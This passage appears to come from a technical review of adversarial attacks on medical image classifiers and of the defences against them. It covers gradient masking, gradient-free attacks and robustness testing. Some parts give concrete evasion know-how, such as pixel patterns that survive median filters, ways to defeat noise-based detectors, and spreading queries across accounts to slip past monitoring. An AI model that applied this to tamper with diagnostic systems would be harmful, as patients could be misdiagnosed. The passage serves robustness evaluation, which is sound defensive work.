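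Random outputs can also make a search choose the wrong candidate. Suppose a parent's true score is 0.88 and its challenger's is 0.86, but the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reading. Differential evolution would then select the worse candidate about 39% of the time. Averaging 25 readings of each would reduce this to about 8%, but would require 25 times as many queries.

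Average success rates can also hide masking, so Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image. If PGD fools the model on 60 of 100 images and differential evolution fools it on 50, including 10 where PGD failed, then PGD missed adversarial examples for those 10 images. Masking may be the reason, even though PGD has the higher average success rate.

Transfer attacks can also provide evidence of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15, then attacked it with a limit of 0.3. FGSM fooled the classifier on 10.12% of images when the attack used the classifier's own gradient, but on 38.54% when it used a substitute model's gradient. A classifier trained with a limit of 0.3 did not show this pattern. At an attack limit of 0.4, direct FGSM fooled it on 29.56% of images and transferred FGSM on 10.30%.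 Both tests used FGSM, so they do not show how a stronger direct attack would have performed.

### Evidence from a gradient-free attack

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested several defences with SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. The attacker draws a random pattern $v$ that contains +1 or −1 for each pixel value, submits the image with the pattern added and subtracted, and estimates each derivative as

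$$g_i = \frac{J(x+\delta v)-J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta\,v_i}$$

Here $J$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and $\delta$ is the size of the trial step. Two queries give a very rough estimate of the gradient for every pixel, and averaging over many patterns improves it. Because the trial step is not infinitely small, it can cross the flat areas that rounding or compression creates.

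SPSA exposed two of the five defences in the table below, while better use of gradients exposed two others:

| Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Stronger test | Accuracy under the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Denoising network, ImageNet | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
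| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | Gradients averaged over random choices | 1% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The denoising network was fully differentiable and had a usable gradient. It looked robust only because its original evaluation used examples made for the undefended classifier. A false claim of robustness therefore does not always involve gradient masking, and a gradient-free attack is not the only way to expose one.

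Against the adversarially trained model, by contrast, SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD, and only 0.2% of images were ones where SPSA succeeded and PGD failed. This is evidence against masking in that model, though Uesato and colleagues call it "far from conclusive".

They think the choice of gradient-free method matters relatively little, but that may be too optimistic for differential evolution. Their ImageNet attacks could change each value by at most 2/255, or about 0.008. In Zarzecki and Arabas's CIFAR-10 tests, standard differential evolution largely failed at a slightly looser limit of 0.01, even without a defence. A tester who used it in their ImageNet attacks might have missed the weaknesses that SPSA found. Evolving signs, as BMI-FGSM does, would suit such a tight limit better.

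### Square Attack and AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the best-known standard test, combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, which is gradient-free but does not use differential evolution. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four attacks fail. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable performed significantly worse under this test.

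Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, then shifts the brightness of random squares and keeps the changes that help the attack. The squares shrink as the search continues. If each of the first squares covers 10% of a 224 by 224 image, it is 71 pixels wide, so one query tests a coordinated change to about 5,000 pixels. This suits an L-infinity budget much better than a candidate that lists thousands of unrelated brightness changes.

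AutoAttack also guards against masking with a loss based on logits. It divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest competitor by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The division keeps the loss on a similar scale even if the model multiplies all its logits by 100. But the loss needs a third logit, so it cannot work on a two-class model, such as one that distinguishes pneumothorax from no finding. Mahmood and colleagues solved this for their ballot classifiers by using only the numerator. Anyone who runs AutoAttack on a two-class medical model needs a similar change.

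### Evolutionary attacks on non-differentiable defences

GenAttack, from 2019, is an evolutionary attack that tries to make the model choose a particular wrong class. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) describes its fitness as rising with the probability of the target class and falling with the probabilities of the others. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents. The mutation rate changes during the search, so the search explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The attack needs no derivative through a rounding or compression step. However, its fitness uses probabilities, so saturated or heavily rounded outputs could hide its progress.

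Lapid and colleagues' own method, QuEry Attack, is untargeted and reads logits instead. It keeps 70 altered images, starting with the same kind of stripes as Square Attack. In each generation, it swaps sections between pairs of images and shifts the brightness of random squares. Unlike differential evolution, it does not build new candidates from scaled differences. Its fitness is

$$\text{fitness} = f_y(\hat{x})-\max_{c\neq y}f_c(\hat{x})+\lambda\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2$$

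where $f_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $f_c$ is the logit of another class, and the last term penalises larger perturbations. Lower values are better.

The researchers tested it on three non-differentiable defences in front of an Inception-v3 network, using up to about 84,000 queries per image. They applied JPEG compression at a quality of 70, reduced each colour channel to eight levels, or smoothed the image by averaging neighbouring pixels. The results at an L-infinity limit of 6/255 were:

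| Defence | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: median queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 | 99.5% | 276 |
| JPEG compression | 93.5% | 287 | 99.5% | 311 |
| Eight colour levels | 96.0% | 72 | 99.5% | 145 |
| Smoothing | 99.0% | 6 | 99.5% | 144 |

None of the defences reduced the success rate, and most made the attack faster. On CIFAR-10, smoothing over a five-pixel window may have removed so much detail from the 32 by 32 images that the classifier became easier to fool. Each test used 200 images, and the tests with and without a defence did not necessarily use the same ones, so the small differences mean little.

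These results show that the defences were ineffective against an attacker who can read logits. They do not measure masking, because Lapid and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the same defended models. They also do not show that evolution was necessary. On the undefended ImageNet classifier, Square Attack had a 99.0% success rate and a median of 263 queries, almost the same as QuEry Attack.

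### Repairing the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can often recover a useful gradient from a masked model instead of using a gradient-free attack. Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to do this for shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces it with a similar differentiable function during backpropagation.

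The simplest substitute for the rounding defence is to act as if rounding did nothing. The gradient of the loss for the rounded three-pixel image is about (−2.27, +1.51, +1.13). An FGSM step of 0.03 produces (0.47, 0.28, 0.63), which the defence rounds to (0.50, 0.25, 0.75). The pneumothorax probability falls to 0.44, so the attack succeeds with a single gradient.

BPDA may need more steps than an ordinary attack because its substitute gradient is approximate. It must also keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the defence in both the forward and backward passes, some attacks became much weaker or failed completely, because the attacker was optimising against a different model.

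For random defences, they used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random choices:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation, such as a particular amount of resizing. The derivatives in the earlier example, +2, −1 and +0.5, average +0.5, so the attacker would move the pixel in the right direction. Ten random choices per step were enough to get useful gradients against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. The defended network's accuracy fell to 0% at an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

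For some defences with many steps, the attacker can search only images that the cleaning process leaves unchanged, so the attack no longer needs a gradient through that process. The attacker can also use BPDA to replace such a process with the identity function, as in the attack on PixelDefend.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Repair | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
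| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | 50% | BPDA | 0% |
| Strongest image transformations | Over 60% | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | BPDA | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a list of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. The image transformations included JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images.

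BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% and SPSA reduced it to 10%, at nearly the same L-infinity limit. The implementations differed, so these results do not rank the two attacks. Uesato and colleagues point out that SPSA required a lot of computation, and they describe gradient-free methods in general as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

Repairing the gradients usually works better than differential evolution when the attacker has the weights, a good substitute is available and the perturbation may cover the whole image. Against a randomised defence, a gradient attack with 100 steps and ten random samples per step needs 1,000 backward passes, which take roughly as much computation as 3,000 queries. Differential evolution with 100 candidates and 100 generations would need about 100,000 queries to average ten readings per candidate, and would still have to search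 a very large space.

Even an attacker who has the model's weights may do better with differential evolution when it is unclear which part of the system masks the gradient, or when no substitute for that part works well. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generator network. Athalye and colleagues showed that the principle behind this defence offers no protection, so BPDA probably missed many adversarial examples. No one has tested whether differential evolution would have found more.

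### Other signs of masking

A gradient-free attack takes many queries, so testers also look for cheaper signs. Athalye and colleagues list four besides a black-box attack that beats a white-box one:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
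- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The ballot classifier showed the second and last of these. An attacker with no effective limit could replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so an accuracy of 64.4% could only mean that the attack was failing.

The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had started treating the five signs as a sufficient test, when the signs do not cover every case of masking, especially in defences that add random noise to the network. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

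*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on random image filters, checks for gradient masking more directly. It compares the computed gradient with the change in the loss when the image moves slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction. The two estimates were close, differing by less than 0.042 in 95% of measurements. The gradients were also neither extremely small nor extremely large.

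Both measurements are necessary. For the rounded three-pixel image, a tiny step does not change the loss and the computed gradient is also zero, so the estimates agree even though the gradient is useless. An accurate local gradient can also lead PGD to a poor local optimum. The researchers who designed the defence also ran the check, so an independent adaptive attack would be stronger evidence.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the gradient through the compression model with random noise and got similar results. They interpret this as gradient masking, because the real gradient had apparently been no more useful than noise. This comparison alone cannot distinguish masking from robustness, because the real gradient and the noise would also both fail if the model had no adversarial examples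 within the budget.

A gradient-free attack can also fail because it doesn't suit the target, which can be mistaken for robustness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) tests a defence for malware detectors and reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. It concludes that similar results across several types of attack indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Similar results support that conclusion only if each attack suits the target. Square Attack changes blocks of neighbouring pixels, and neighbouring features of a computer program may be unrelated.

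*Fluently Lying* (2026) found that white-box attacks on an object detector had a strong effect, while transferred attacks had almost none. Gradient masking would usually produce the opposite pattern. The paper acknowledges that it did not run query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack suite.

Newer defences have also created new ways for attacks to compute the wrong gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many steps. Earlier attacks computed the gradients through those steps incorrectly, but the researchers' DiffBreak tool computes them correctly. The review concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across deterministic models, random models, models that combine several types of input, and AI agents.

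## Which defences of medical models withstand attacks that use no gradients?

There is little evidence that any defence of a medical model reliably withstands attacks that use no gradients. Recent papers often test medical defences only with gradient-based attacks, and a defence can pass such tests by hiding the gradient. Adversarial training has the best experimental support, mainly against small changes to the whole image. A mathematical certificate can rule out every attack that changes up to a given number of pixels, but it also stops the model from responding to a real lesion of that size.

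### Defensive distillation

Distillation hides gradients by pushing the model's probabilities close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples. This saturation can also stall differential evolution, so a failed search may not be evidence of robustness. Anyone who distils a medical classifier should test it with gradient-free attacks on its logits, even if the finished product never displays them.

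### Filtering and denoising

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine in the 3 by 3 patch around it. Suppose a one-pixel attack has set the centre of this patch to 240:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&102&101\\99&240&103\\98&101&100\end{pmatrix}$$

In order, the values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103 and 240. The middle value is 101, so the filter replaces 240 with 101, which removes the attack.

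In a smooth area like this one, a bright value survives the median filter if it fills at least five of the nine pixels in a patch. The attacker can therefore set a pixel and its four direct neighbours to 240, forming a small plus sign. The patch around the centre contains all five bright pixels, so its median is 240. Every other patch contains at most four, so the filter removes the arms of the plus. The classifier then receives a single bright pixel, as in the original attack.

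The filter raises the number of changed pixels from one to five, but it doesn't enlarge the search space, because a candidate still needs only three numbers, for the column, row and grey value of the plus.

Near corners and irregular edges, changing one pixel can be enough to alter the median. If a patch contains four values of 200 and five of 100, its median is 100, but changing one of the 100s to 240 raises the median to 200. An attacker who queries the filtered system will find such places without knowing that the filter exists, because the search scores each image after filtering. A tester who reuses pixels chosen for the unfiltered classifier may miss these places and overrate the defence.

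The filter also does little against smooth changes to the whole image, because if every pixel in a patch becomes three levels brighter, the median also rises by three levels.

Filtering is riskier for medical images than for ordinary photographs. A median filter removes a real bright spot of 2 by 2 pixels as readily as it removes pixels changed by an attack. In their medical survey, Dong and colleagues warn that the regions that distinguish one diagnosis from another often cover only a few pixels, so pre-processing can easily destroy them.

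Learned denoisers are designed to be more selective. Morshed and colleagues list one that replaces suspicious patches and stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, though it may also alter clean parts of the image. They also list JPEG compression, which cut attack success to 12.5% at a quality setting of 20 but left visible artefacts. These figures come from images of 32 by 32 pixels and don't measure how well the methods preserve a small lesion.

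The medical entry in the same list is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. On children's chest X-rays, it recovered 16% of accuracy under PGD and struggled with the imbalance between classes. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, which appears to be the original study, developed the autoencoder using FGSM and PGD images. Both attacks use gradients, so the result is little evidence of how the defence handles one-pixel attacks, even though it appears in a review of them. An autoencoder is also differentiable, so a white-box attacker can follow the gradient through both the autoencoder and the classifier.

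Kim and Yoo, in *Data Poisoning Attack Defense and Evolutionary Domain Adaptation* (2025), remove the effects of an attack from heart MRI scans used to train a segmentation model. Several hospitals train the model together, and the attacker corrupts the training data of some of them. The defence separates the features needed to rebuild a scan from those needed to segment it, then rebuilds the scan from the first set, because FGSM shifted those features much less. Kim and Yoo used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which all follow gradients. The word "evolutionary" in the title refers to how they adapt the model to different scanners, not to an attack.

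Tsai, Lee and colleagues tested their noise removal against one-pixel attacks. This kind of test is much stronger if the attack's search queries the complete system, including the denoiser.

### Random noise

A defence can add random noise to each image, so that the same image gets a slightly different score each time it is submitted. This can disrupt differential evolution by making the scores it stores unreliable, though it doesn't remove adversarial examples.

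Suppose 100 candidates all have a true score of 0.88, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest reading will typically be about 0.75. The search records that reading and then rejects better challengers whose true score is 0.80. The attacker can fix this by querying parents again in every generation, which doubles the number of queries.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested noise on tokenizers, a newer type of medical system. A tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed set. Another model can classify the codes directly, or a decoder can turn them back into an image for an ordinary classifier. The researchers attacked four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images.

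One of their attacks needs no diagnostic labels. It uses the tokenizer's gradients to push its internal representation of the image as far as possible past the point where the codes change. These were the average AUCs when a classifier read the codes directly:

| Tokenizer | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, noise added to pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.913 | 0.104 | 0.828 |
| UniTok | 0.903 | 0.409 | 0.835 |
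| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.871 | 0.728 | 0.738 |
| FSQ | 0.786 | 0.596 | 0.597 |

The L-infinity limit was 8/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals four of the usual 255 brightness levels. Noise substantially helped the two tokenizers that the attack had damaged most but barely helped the others.

A second defence adds noise to the tokenizer's choice of codes and takes a majority vote over repeated runs. It kept 73% to 94% of the clean AUC against label-free attacks. But against an attack that used the diagnostic labels, the AUC fell to zero on all four tokenizers, so every healthy image was ranked as more likely to be diseased than every diseased image.

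All the attacks in the study use gradients. Noise may be less useful against one-pixel attacks, because it cannot mask a very large change. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts a typical pixel by up to about 8 levels, which is three times the size of an L-infinity perturbation of 0.01. But Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack changed its pixel's value by well over 100 levels on average.

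### Detectors

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to reject altered images. Morshed and colleagues describe one built for one-pixel attacks on the breast tissue patches that Korpihalkola and colleagues also used. A variational autoencoder rebuilds each patch, and the detector measures how far the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$ differs from the original $x$ with the Minkowski distance:

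$$D_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-\hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The detector worked best with $p$ = 7. A high power helps because it makes the largest error dominate the distance. Suppose the autoencoder is normally off by 0.05 at each of 4,096 pixels, but by 0.8 at an altered pixel that it fails to reproduce. With $p$ = 1, the altered pixel raises the distance from 204.8 to 205.6, which would be easy to miss. With $p$ = 7, it raises the distance from 0.16 to 0.80.

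The detector found 100% of the attacks but also flagged some harmless artefacts. Dust or a staining fault can produce the same kind of isolated error. A pixel that blends in with its neighbours would be harder to detect, but Korpihalkola and colleagues' colour-matched attack was also much less likely to fool the classifier. Evading the detector may therefore conflict with fooling the classifier, so the detector could make one-pixel attacks harder even for an attacker who knows about it. Testing this would require including the detector in the attack's search.

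Differential evolution makes it easy to attack a classifier and its detector together. The attacker can minimise the fitness $P+\lambda A$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct class, $A$ is the detector's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the alarm matters. If the system only accepts or rejects an image, the attacker can give every rejected candidate the worst possible fitness.

Another detector in the review searches exhaustively and found more than 99% of attacks on MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a 224 by 224 medical image has 64 times as many, so the same search would be much slower.

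*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a more recent medical detector based on added noise. The detector classifies an image, adds weak random noise and classifies it again. It repeats the noise eight times and takes the median. If the prediction moves by more than a threshold, it treats the image as adversarial. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in clean images.

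Across three networks and three types of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs), the detector caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. The "up to 99.8%" accuracy quoted in the abstract is the best detection rate for a single combination of attack, network and dataset. Even a 3% false alarm rate could be a burden, because a hospital that processes 1,000 genuine images a day would have to check about 30 of them.

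The choice of attacks also favoured the detector. FGSM, PGD and a similar method called BIM stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The resulting images were probably close to that boundary, where a little noise can change the prediction back. An attacker could continue until the model was confident in the wrong class and choose a perturbation that still works after noise is added.

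Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska didn't try an adaptive attack against their method, though they claim that nobody can craft one. Expectation over Transformation, which averages gradients over random choices, is designed for attacking methods like theirs. A gradient-free attacker could average the model's scores over the original and eight noisy copies, which would increase a search of 10,100 queries to 90,900. That is feasible on a downloaded model. The researchers acknowledge that the detector would be weaker against attacks that add a whole patch, since weak noise hardly changes a patch. The same argument applies to a strongly altered pixel.

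Other detectors examine a network's internal features. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* summarises Ma and colleagues' finding that the features of adversarial medical images are easy to separate from those of clean ones. A common method measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska point out that an attacker can defeat this method by matching the features it checks. Such detectors are therefore useful against standard attacks, but an adaptive search might still evade them.

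### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to change the classifier's decisions on altered images, so it can remove adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues write the usual form as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds a perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the resulting images.

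PGD usually supplies the perturbations, because a differential evolution search for every training image would take far more computation.

Training against an L-infinity attack doesn't necessarily protect against a few large changes. With a limit of 8/255, the model never trains on an image in which one pixel has moved by 100 levels. A linear model shows how the two kinds of robustness can diverge. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.8, and every pixel starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

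| Weights in the model | Largest effect of changing every pixel by 8/255 | Largest effect of changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weights of 0.01 | 3.14 | 0.005 |
| 10 weights of 2 | 0.63 | 1.0 |

The first model withstands a one-pixel attack but not the L-infinity attack, and the second does the opposite. The effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the sum of the weights, while the effect of a one-pixel attack depends on the largest weight. Training could therefore reduce the effect of the L-infinity attack by concentrating the weight on a few pixels, but this would increase the effect of the one-pixel attack.

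In medical tests, robustness to one gradient-based attack has failed to carry over even to another. Loughzali and colleagues trained the encoders of their tokenizers on adversarial images. Average AUCs were 0.800 to 0.915 under an attack with the objective used in training, but fell to about zero on three of the four tokenizers under a Carlini–Wagner attack. BPDA, which attacks the defended model directly with an approximate gradient, was about as damaging. The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from hidden gradients.

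*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports better results. Adversarial training made its classifiers substantially more robust, and increasing the share of adversarial examples in the training set made them more robust still. But the paper's attacks use an image generator to make realistic changes, so the results don't show how the classifiers would respond to a few altered pixels. Paul and colleagues did test their adversarially trained ensemble against a one-pixel attack.

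### ROG and AutoAttack for 3D scans

Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) report the most systematic of these tests on medical segmentation in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*. They adapted AutoAttack to 3D scans and used it to test ROG, their own segmentation network, on ten organ and tumour tasks in CT and MRI.

AutoAttack was designed for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. For segmentation, Daza and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reduces the Dice score below half the average clean score for that task. If the average is 0.74, the threshold is 0.37, so an attack that lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.40 counts as a failure even though the mask is much less useful. An attack on a difficult scan with a clean score of 0.35 would count as a success even if it changed nothing.

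To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training on 3D scans, the study used Free adversarial training. This method uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network's weights, and repeats this five times on each batch of scans. The perturbation's L-infinity limit was 8/255.

The breakdown by attack appears to describe ROG before adversarial training:

| Attack | Average Dice |
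|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 0.12 |
| APGD with the DLR loss | 0.36 |
| FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary | 0.74 |
| Square Attack, gradient-free | 0.58 |

FAB found no adversarial examples, so a test that used only FAB would have made an undefended network look perfectly robust. The researchers suspect that FAB's linear approximation of the decision boundary doesn't suit segmentation.

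Square Attack consistently found adversarial examples, but was much weaker than APGD with cross-entropy. It was limited to 500 to 5,000 queries, while even a cube with sides of 96 voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) has 884,736 values to search over. Its lower success may be due to this limit as much as to the network's robustness.

Free adversarial training generally improved robustness, and in most tasks it reduced accuracy on clean scans only slightly. Large organs such as the liver benefited more than other structures. Daza and colleagues also report that ROG did far better under attack than nnU-Net, the strongest publicly available competitor. But nnU-Net had no adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show that ROG's architecture is more robust. On clean test scans, nnU-Net had a higher average Dice score than ROG (0.75 vs. 0.69).

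AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so this is a better test of gradient-free attacks than most. But all four of AutoAttack's attacks can change the whole scan by small amounts, so the results don't show whether ROG would withstand a differential evolution attack that changes only a few voxels.

### Certified limits on changed pixels

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the model's output. It therefore covers every attack within that budget, whether or not the attack uses gradients.

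One way to certify a limit on changed pixels is to let many classifiers vote, each on a different part of the image. Suppose the software divides a 224 by 224 image into 101 separate groups of about 497 pixels. Each classifier sees one group, so an altered pixel can change only one vote. If the correct class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe against

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

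changed pixels. With 70 votes to 31, $r$ is 19. Changing 19 votes would leave the correct class ahead by 51 to 50, while a 20th could reverse the result.

In medicine, the same guarantee can make a model miss small lesions. If a healthy image has a certified limit of 19 pixels and a real lesion then changes only 19 pixels, the label is guaranteed to remain "healthy", because the certificate applies whether an attack or a disease changed the pixels. This limit may be acceptable for a large pneumonia, but not for a tiny calcium deposit in a mammogram.

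The certificate applies only to the image as the voters receive it. If the software shrinks a scan before classification, changing one pixel of the original can change several pixels of the smaller image, depending on the resizing method.

A certificate also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that calls every patient healthy would be perfectly stable. Loughzali and colleagues certified one of their noise-based defences with randomized smoothing, which guarantees stability within a certain distance rather than for a number of changed pixels. On two datasets, the method certified at least 98% of images for the FSQ tokenizer, although accuracy with that tokenizer was exactly 50%, no better than chance.

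### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A hospital can also protect a model by controlling what an attacker sees and submits. These measures differ in their effect on the two main black-box strategies:

| Measure | Differential evolution | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return only the class label | Removes the gradual fitness value for a classifier | No effect |
| Round the probabilities | Creates ties between similar candidates | No effect |
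| Limit the number of queries | Stops or delays long searches | Little effect, since one submission may be enough |
| Look for near-identical submissions | Can reveal a search in progress | No effect on a single submission |
| Verify a signature on each image | Blocks changes made after signing | Blocks the same changes |

Returning only labels does much less for segmentation, because the finished mask still gives the search a Dice score to lower.

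A limit of 100 queries a day would make a 10,100-query search take 101 days. But Pixel-SOO, which evolves a growing list of pixels, averaged only about 640 queries on everyday photographs, and would take a week. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, and a strict limit might interfere with a busy hospital's normal work.

Monitoring can detect a differential evolution search because the attacker submits thousands of copies of the same X-ray with a few pixels changed. Exact file comparison would miss the similarity, but comparing small thumbnails would reveal it. Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 16 by 16 averages blocks of 196 pixels, so changing one pixel by 200 levels changes one thumbnail pixel by about one level. The attacker could rotate or crop each copy to avoid detection, but this would also alter the model's scores and make candidates harder to compare.

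None of this helps if the attacker can run the model privately. Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked an open-source detector, which anyone can download and query without limit.

Transfer attacks also avoid these measures. Malik generated perturbations on a U-Net and applied them to another network, SegResNet, on abdominal CT scans. PGD with a limit of 8/255 hardly transferred, reducing the Dice score from 80.8 to 79.8 out of 100. An attack that changes the frequencies in the scan reduced it to 34.4. The effect depends heavily on the data. At a weaker setting, the frequency attack reduced the Dice score from 80.9 to 25.6 on another collection of abdominal scans, but only from 74.7 to 71.8 on head and neck scans.

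Loughzali and colleagues attacked LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, without needing access to the model itself. They prepared their label-free attack on MedITok, the public tokenizer that LLaVA-Med uses, so hiding LLaVA-Med's scores or limiting queries would not have prevented it. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on their scale, only 1% of LLaVA-Med's answers were still correct, though the test covered just 99 answers.

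### Signing images

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed an image since a trusted scanner produced it. The scanner calculates a short code from the complete file and signs it with a secret key. Before the model runs, the hospital's software recalculates the code and checks the signature. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so the check fails regardless of how the attacker chose the pixel.

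Signing images protects against some of the attack routes described in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, such as altering images in transit between systems. The hospital has to check the signature before resizing or compressing the image, since those steps also change pixels. If an attacker controls the software between the check and the model, the signature no longer protects the image.

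A signature also cannot protect against changes made before signing. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* considers tampering at the scanner and with the physical sample. Similarly, if the dishonest dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' insurance example controls the camera and its key, the insurer will receive an altered photograph with a valid signature. The insurer would need a camera that signs each image internally and keeps the key inaccessible to the user.

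### A minimum test set for a medical defence

Researchers should test a claimed defence against attacks with different kinds of access to the model and different budgets. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) tested models for tissue slides against six attacks, including AutoAttack and Square Attack. AutoAttack already contains Square Attack, but its combined result doesn't show how much damage an attacker could do without gradients, so it is useful to run Square Attack separately as well.

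For differential evolution and few-pixel attacks, a reasonable minimum would add several tests:

| Test | Suggested setting | Weakness it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | All test images, with small lesions reported separately | Lost accuracy, deleted findings or false alarms |
| Multi-step gradient attack | Logit loss, several restarts, and BPDA or averaged gradients where needed | Adversarial examples behind a hidden gradient |
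| Square Attack | The same L-infinity limit and at least 5,000 queries | Examples that the gradient attack missed |
| Differential evolution and a sparse random search | 1, 5 and 20 pixels, with 10,000 queries each | Large changes to a few pixels |
| Label-only attack | The same images and budgets | Reliance on hidden or saturated scores |
| Transfer attack | At least two substitute models, with confident adversarial examples | Reliance on secret weights or query limits |

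Every attack should target the complete system, including filters, noise and detectors. If the system has a median filter, the search should be able to alter clusters of pixels as well as single pixels. If it has a detector, an attack should count as successful only when the model is wrong and the detector accepts the image. The tester should also remove query limits and read the logits, to measure the model's robustness separately from the protection that restricted access provides.

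The report should count an image as safe under a given budget only if every attack with that budget fails. It should also separate missed disease from false alarms, since a model can do well on average and still have a serious weakness in one direction. Even if all the attacks fail on 100 randomly chosen images, the true share they could break may still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 images with no successful attacks.
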